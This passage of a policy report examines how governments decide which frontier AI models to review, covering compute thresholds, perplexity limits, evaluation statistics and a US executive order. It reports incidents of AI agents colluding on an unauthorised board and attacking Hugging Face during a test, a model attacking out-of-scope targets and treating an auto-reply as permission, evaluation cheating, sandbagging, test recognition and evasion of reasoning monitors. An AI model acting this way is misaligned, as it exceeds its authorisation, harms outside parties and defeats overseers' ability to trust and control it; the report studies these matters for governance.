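The accounting rules matter when a model is close to a limit. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The developer must also count post-training, the computation done after the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20% of the total. At 20%, a model whose main run used 9 × 10²⁴ would have a total of 1.125 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's limit. The Commission also counts the computation used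 to generate artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Exploratory research that only taught the staff something does not count.

### Revenue, designation and comparison

California and New York also consider the developer's size, and apply their strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Maldonado describes California's threshold in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). This spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains an extremely capable model before selling anything. Research spending is a better measure in such a case, because developers spend that money before the model exists.

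Under designation, an official decides which models to examine. The US order of June 2026 gives that decision to the NSA's director. The official can choose an unusual model that no formula would select, and can use secret intelligence about attackers. But someone has to tell the official that the model exists, and a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be chosen.

Comparing a model with the best existing ones avoids fixed numbers. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on a test, new models that score 65 and 80 are both frontier models. This definition doesn't have to be rewritten as the technology improves. However, testers have to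 examine a model before they can rank it, so comparison is a poor way to choose which models to examine. Rank also doesn't measure danger. A model that could help someone attack a bank would leave the category once better models had been widely deployed for a year, even if the attack still worked.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that basing regulation directly on whether a model has dangerous abilities, as some people would prefer, would give its developer a reason not to look for them.

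### The European presumption

The EU uses compute, comparison and designation together. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Officials can't easily make that comparison in advance, so the Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A system that only plays chess or predicts the weather stays outside these rules, however much compute its training used, because it is not general-purpose.

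The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run. The developer of the model trained on 20 trillion tokens could therefore have to notify the Commission months before there is anything to test. If it used 15 trillion tokens, it would not have to send a notice, but it would have to keep tracking its compute, even after release. The notice is short, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining how the provider estimated it.

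A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can send its arguments with the notice. It might show poor test results, or forecast them from smaller models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't argue that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to reduce a systemic risk, not as evidence that the model never had one. The EU therefore classifies models as if their safeguards were absent. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

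The Commission can also designate a model below the compute limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this power as a way to cover risky models that fall below the limit.

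### What a compute count misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it as significantly better than any other frontier model of the time, particularly in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in those subjects, though its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding. A screening threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably have missed small models with the coding skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

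Models like these get much of their ability from inference compute, the computation used to answer each request, and they usually do better with more of it. Ansari (2026) examined compute thresholds in *Beyond Training* and found that all of them ignored inference. In his hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But a developer does not know before release how much computation its customers will buy for each answer.

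Post-training can also bring large gains with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements after the main run had the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, one form of post-training, usually uses less than 1% of the original run's compute. A developer could add 1% to a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stay under the EU's limit. With gains as large as the research found, the model would perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A different company that did the fine-tuning would become a provider under the EU rules only if it used more than a third of the original compute.

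Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, leaves another gap. The Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. But it treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the gap is probably widest when one company distils another's model. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendment removed them.

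Training methods also become more efficient. If a new method halved the compute needed for a given ability, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and would not have to give notice. But training budgets keep growing, so more models cross any fixed limit each year. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden's order introduced that figure. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the limit by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Rijo reports that Epoch had already counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above the EU's lower limit by June 2025. A fixed limit can therefore miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently while still covering too many models to keep the list short.

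Heim and Koessler acknowledged most of these weaknesses in 2024. They defended compute only as a first filter, and argued that a model's safeguards should normally depend on tests of the model itself. Compute is useful as a first filter because it rises with a model's ability, developers can estimate it before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, the filter also excludes small developers.

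California's governor, Gavin Newsom, doubted even this use. After vetoing an earlier AI bill in September 2024, he asked whether regulators should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks", as quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Heim and Koessler think the two approaches work together, because regulators can use compute to decide which models' risks to evaluate. California's law, passed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

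A compute threshold used as a first filter can miss dangerous models, which is more serious than catching harmless ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and perhaps a round of tests, but a dangerous model below it may not be examined at all. Most of the problems that have grown since 2024 involve dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Compute still gives the earliest warning of the largest new models, but regulators need a second route, such as the EU's designation power, for the small ones.

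### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The law would apply to all of a covered company's risky activities, including its work on small models, so it would have covered OpenAI's o1-mini regardless of what the model cost to train.

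They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or dozens of small models might do together what none could do alone. With a rule about developers, no one has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could report regularly on what it has found in all its models, and before any major decision likely to add substantial abilities or risks.

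One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to another objection, that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They say only that society would then need to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

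The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers compute thresholds combined with other measures to thresholds for developers. Keeping some criterion for models is useful in practice because an agency that knows OpenAI is covered still has to decide which of OpenAI's models its few testers should examine first. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a mixed rule a sensible intermediate step. Such a rule could cover all the risky activities of any developer that had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations.

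### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The published scores are logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

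A lower score means better predictions. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI associates scores below 0.8 with new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and says a model that scored about 0.76 (a probability of 47%) began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to emerge at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

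He wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. A government could also use perplexity to screen models. Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect a more efficient training method, because the score improves even if the number of operations stays the same.

The biggest weakness of a perplexity screen is that it measures only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In his newsletter, Zvi points out that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity screen would have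 missed nearly all of it. The graph may be unreliable, though, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period.

That problem is worse across companies, because developers use different tokens, training data and test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Microsoft published a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but could do so only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data, which came from OpenAI's own code and is not available to other companies. For other developers, Microsoft suggested bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text instead of per token.

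A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their models score worse on the test. A company could do this without making its model much less capable by leaving material similar to the test out of the training data. Regulators would probably need a secret test text and the power to inspect training data.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. Pachocki has not suggested a number or a date for the first limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* doubted whether Anthropic and the developers of models with downloadable weights would accept a limit. For now, perplexity is more useful for tracking one company's progress than for deciding which companies' models a government should test.

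### When review should start

An early review has little to examine, while a late one may come after the harm. The table sets out the main options.

| Start of review | What reviewers can examine | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Planned compute; security plans | Smaller experiments |
| After pre-training | Perplexity; early tests of ability | Theft of the model or its training methods |
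| Before wide use by employees | Most abilities, without final safeguards | Accidents during training or testing |
| Before trusted partners get access | Most abilities and some safeguards | Weeks of use inside the company |
| Before general release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse or leaks through partners |

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them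 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that agents from its own test were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August.

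None of this required public access to a model. A review tied to general release would have come too late. The US order's earlier window might have too, because a developer can run hacking tests long before it offers the government access. A compute notice would arrive in time, but officials would learn from it only that a large model was coming, not how the company planned to contain its agents.

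Moving the capability tests earlier would not solve this either, because the attack happened during a capability test. Someone has to check that the test network is isolated before the agents start work. That step checks the company's procedures more than its model, so the incident supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers. They had warned a year earlier that serious risks could arise during training and internal use.

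EU rules come closer to covering this period. The Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's life, and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks continuously from then on. But these duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A private hacking test does not clearly meet either condition.

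Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's abilities are hardest to determine while it is still learning, so a full review before training could hold up a harmless project on the basis of a forecast. A sensible schedule would require only a compute notice before training, then a security check before agents run with access to tools, and capability tests before employees use the model widely. Reviewers would test the safeguards before release, once the developer had finished them.

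## Deciding from test results whether a model is dangerous enough

When a tester reports that a model broke into a practice network, an official still has to decide whether that justifies delaying a release. UK AISI published enough about its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview for readers to follow this process from the choice of tasks to the final judgement.

### One evaluation from start to finish

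Testers first choose tasks that represent the threat. UK AISI had long used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack's 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the simulation does not test whether a model could get in from outside.

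The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step known as elicitation, because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress near that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. In a separate set of tests, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Those scores are therefore unsuitable for deciding whether to clear a model for release.

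Evaluators must also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI explained that, in a later cyber test, UK AISI disabled a model's classifiers to measure its underlying capability. The result shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. Testing with safeguards on shows how hard they are to get around. Officials need both results because safeguards can fail suddenly. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

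Testers also need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. UK AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. On its chemistry and biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Such baselines can be rough. For the institute's shorter cyber tasks, testers timed human experts on a little over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Comparing a model with an expert also doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps an attacker. To measure that, testers would have to compare attackers who use the model with similar attackers who have only ordinary hacking tools.

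Finally, someone has to judge what the results mean. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence that it could not attack the equipment itself.

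### Three successes in ten attempts

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer can improve a model substantially without changing its name.

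With only ten attempts, the measured success rate depends heavily on luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 to 31% |
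| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |

The first row is easy to check. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

A model that failed every attempt could therefore still succeed almost a third of the time. The April and May intervals also overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable. The two scores on The Last Ones do not establish that the newer version was better, though the Cooling Tower result is further evidence that it was. The intervals account only for chance, not for how closely the range resembles a hospital's network.

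Suppose a government restricts any model that "can complete" an attack like this one. If one success is enough, both versions qualify. If the model must succeed more often than it fails, neither result is conclusive, because both intervals include 50%. If it must succeed 80% of the time, the older version is below the threshold based on the April result, while the newer one might be above or below it.

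If a single success is enough to put a model over the threshold, the result depends on how many times the testers try. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.5% chance in fifty. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore have a reason to stop testing early. But attackers can also try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, unless a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

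The rule would also miss attacks by a person and a model working together. A model that always stopped at step 22 would never complete the range alone, but a skilled criminal might need help with exactly those 22 steps.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Since nobody can safely rehearse a biological attack, testers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and frontier models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group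 each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but chance could explain either difference.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

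The trial therefore neither shows nor excludes a dangerous amount of uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Whether the pooled estimate is reassuring depends on the threshold. If a government considered a tripling of novices' success dangerous, the interval would be some evidence that these models fell short of that on a typical task, but the result would be inconclusive if the limit were a doubling.

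Several features of the trial could have made the models look less useful than they were. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models had no safety classifiers, so the result is little evidence of how well safeguards would have worked.

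The evidence is weaker still for later models. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, mistakes that a better model might not make. The researchers warned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

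UK AISI got a more worrying result from a different measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The two findings are compatible, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In the trial, people with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks, but they got further through the work at 21 of 22 recorded steps. A government that treated workable plans as evidence of danger would probably act much earlier than one that waited for completed experiments.

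### Chemistry questions with good and bad uses

Trials with people take months, so testers also use sets of questions they can put to a new model within days. DualChem, which CAISI developed with Scale AI, contains 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhDs checked them. A Scale researcher gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, a process that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one, according to FedScoop.

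Testers can mark the answer to a chemistry question right or wrong, but they can't tell from the question alone whether a student or a poisoner asked it. A model that refuses every such question is safer for the public but less useful to chemists. If testers counted its refusals as wrong answers, it would look less capable than it is. Officials therefore need to know both how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct.

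Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. They often rated the danger of the questions differently from experts. Even when a model recognised that a question had a harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers expected models to answer more often when the benefits were high and the risks low, but found no such pattern.

A score of 67% is hard to turn into a threshold. It doesn't show whether the correct answers included the few that would remove a poisoner's main obstacle, or whether a novice could use them in a laboratory. DualChem could help officials decide which models need closer testing and can reveal weak safeguards. But it can't establish uplift unless someone also measures how well people do without a model.

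### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All these tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when asked. Testers also measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unasked or against its instructions. A model that is very good at hacking but has no tendency to misbehave is dangerous mainly when an attacker uses it, while a model that often exceeds its instructions can also cause harm while working for an honest user.

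In September 2026 UK AISI published results on how often GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, attacked software outside the scope of simulated security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. After UK AISI made the limits explicit, Astra still sometimes attacked simulated targets beyond them. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated the automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval.

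In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because propensity depends heavily on the situation. A model might improve in most situations while getting worse in a few. UK AISI also drew on earlier incidents to find failures, so its 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use.

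Rare misbehaviour is hard to measure in advance. If testers run a model 1,000 times and see nothing wrong, its true failure rate could still be 0.37%, by the method used for the cyber range. If customers gave the model a million tasks a month, it could misbehave about 3,700 times a month. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explaining that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

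The US order's term "advanced cyber capabilities" does not clearly cover a model's propensity to use them. If the term covers only skill, two models with the same hacking skill would get the same score even if one attacked outside targets in 29% of runs and the other never did.

### Models that recognise tests

UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it has reason to think nobody can get hurt. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low.

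The reverse mistake is also possible. In late July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations during cyber tests in which UK AISI had allowed internet access. Willison quotes the institute's report of 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts. The actions failed, and UK AISI knew of no real harm, but it was unsure how far the model in the most serious case understood that its targets were real.

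Hiding every sign of a test is difficult. When UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person running it. A capable model could use such knowledge to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it can. UK AISI has tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Models can also get scores that are too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, although finding the shortcut may itself take a worrying skill. Testers can look for both problems by reading the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that models like Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when told to.

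### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful for comparing models when all the best ones pass. UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks had nearly reached that point by May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task they could handle. In September, Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

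UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Officials using the range as a threshold would have seen models go, without warning, from never passing to always passing in a single generation.

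Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limitations of the result. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off. UK AISI had also misconfigured a router. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that this gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, though no login credentials. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

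Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer as models improve. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges at four levels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy level, and from 17% to 39% on the hard level. Neither model solved any elite challenges, so the test could still measure improvement in a better model. The difficulty labels were imperfect, though, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

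A test can also lose its value if developers train on its questions. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason, and a classified benchmark like the American one has the same protection. But outsiders can't easily check whether a secret test has become too easy for current models.

### The burden of proof in the Astra case

A government can wait to act until someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can act whenever nobody can rule that out. The first rule favours the developer when the evidence is unclear, while the second requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough.

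OpenAI had used the second approach before Astra. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model would reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the higher of its two levels. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

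On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its evidence included two demonstrations. In one, the model built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the other, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI decided that it needed safeguards against both attackers using the model and the model taking unauthorised action itself.

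If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion, its stricter controls would have started 25 days later. A government that insisted on outside confirmation from a hardened range might have waited much longer. UK AISI's Zero Energy results appeared three months after the designation, when Astra was already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute thought these results supported the Critical rating.

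Testing can prove that a model has an ability if the model succeeds even once, but it can't rule the ability out, however often the model fails. This is a reason to act before there is proof, particularly when the abilities are dangerous during development. Testing for them can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

But taken literally, "cannot rule out" would block every model. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Testers would need 72 straight failures to bring that upper limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. Even then, someone could object that a better prompt or a larger budget would have worked. A government that adopted this rule would have to say how much doubt it accepts, or developers couldn't know when they had tested enough.

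### False alarms and misses

Officials can hold back a model that would have done little harm (a false alarm) or allow the release of a dangerous one (a miss). Suppose they consider a model dangerous if it completes a range 30% of the time and harmless if it does so 5% of the time. The table shows how often three possible rules would misclassify each model.

| Restrict the model if it succeeds in | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm on the harmless model |
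|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 attempts | 3% | 40% |
| At least 3 of 10 attempts | 38% | 1% |
| At least 6 of 40 attempts | 1% | 1% |

With ten attempts, changing how strict the rule is reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but forty attempts would let officials make both rare. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so forty runs would cost about $6,700, far less than delaying a frontier model or a serious attack would. More attempts would not correct for an unrealistic range or a model that recognises the test.

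The right balance also depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the damage that intervention would prevent, officials should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a month's delay costs $200 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. Officials should impose the delay if the chance of danger is above 4%, which is far short of proof. The cost of the delay should include harm to defenders, who could have used the model to find and repair flaws.

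A delay may also prevent only part of the damage, because other developers catch up. In July 2026 UK AISI found that leading models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. If the delay in the example prevented only a tenth of the damage, officials would need a 29% chance of danger to justify it. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if banks and utilities use the extra time to repair their systems.

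Cheaper interventions need less evidence. If stricter controls on a company's internal use cost $5 million and would prevent the full $5 billion in harm, a 0.1% chance of danger would be enough to justify them. In August, OpenAI limited some internal work while it was still uncertain about Astra. This fits the same reasoning, since those limits needed less evidence than cancelling the release would have.

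## The United States review and its classified threshold

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA choose the threshold and classifies the tests behind it. Only section 3 of the order covers the review. That section sets up a benchmark and a voluntary framework, and states that it does not create mandatory licensing. UK AISI, by contrast, publishes enough about its tests for outsiders to debate where a threshold should lie.

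### Section 3, step by step

Three officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the benchmark: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA's director. They also had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the director of NIST. The White House text does not mention CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models.

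The benchmark must measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. The three officials who develop the benchmark and threshold must consult NIST during that work, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it again before making a determination.

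The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it refers to the threshold, in which case the order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. Commentators generally assume that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, and the drafters probably meant that.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, even while the model is under development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". That access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The developer can also work with the government to choose the partners.

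The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release. The order added the designation, gave the government access before the other partners, and let officials help choose those partners.

A developer that wants banks and utilities to have a model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no minimum gap between these partners' access and general release, so the developer could sell the model to everyone on 2 October, leaving the banks and utilities one day to repair their systems.

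The order also does not specify how a review ends. Officials do not have to approve the model, write down their findings, or tell the developer what to fix. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it expires.

The order also sets no criteria for choosing partners. It gives only two purposes: secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes him and gives Anthropic as an example, because the Defense Department had already labelled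 the company a supply-chain risk.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which officials give early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. A party committee would hardly count as critical infrastructure, but "secure innovation" could cover almost anyone, and officials do not have to publish the list of organisations with access or their reasons for choosing them. In early August, De Mooy said roughly 100 organisations had access and found no published criteria for eligibility.

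### What a developer can refuse

The order's steps differ in how much choice they leave to the developer.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | No |
| Setting the threshold | The NSA's director, after consultation | No |
| Designating a model | Probably the NSA's director | No |
| Asking whether a model meets the threshold | The developer | Yes |
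| Giving up to 30 days' access | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Yes |

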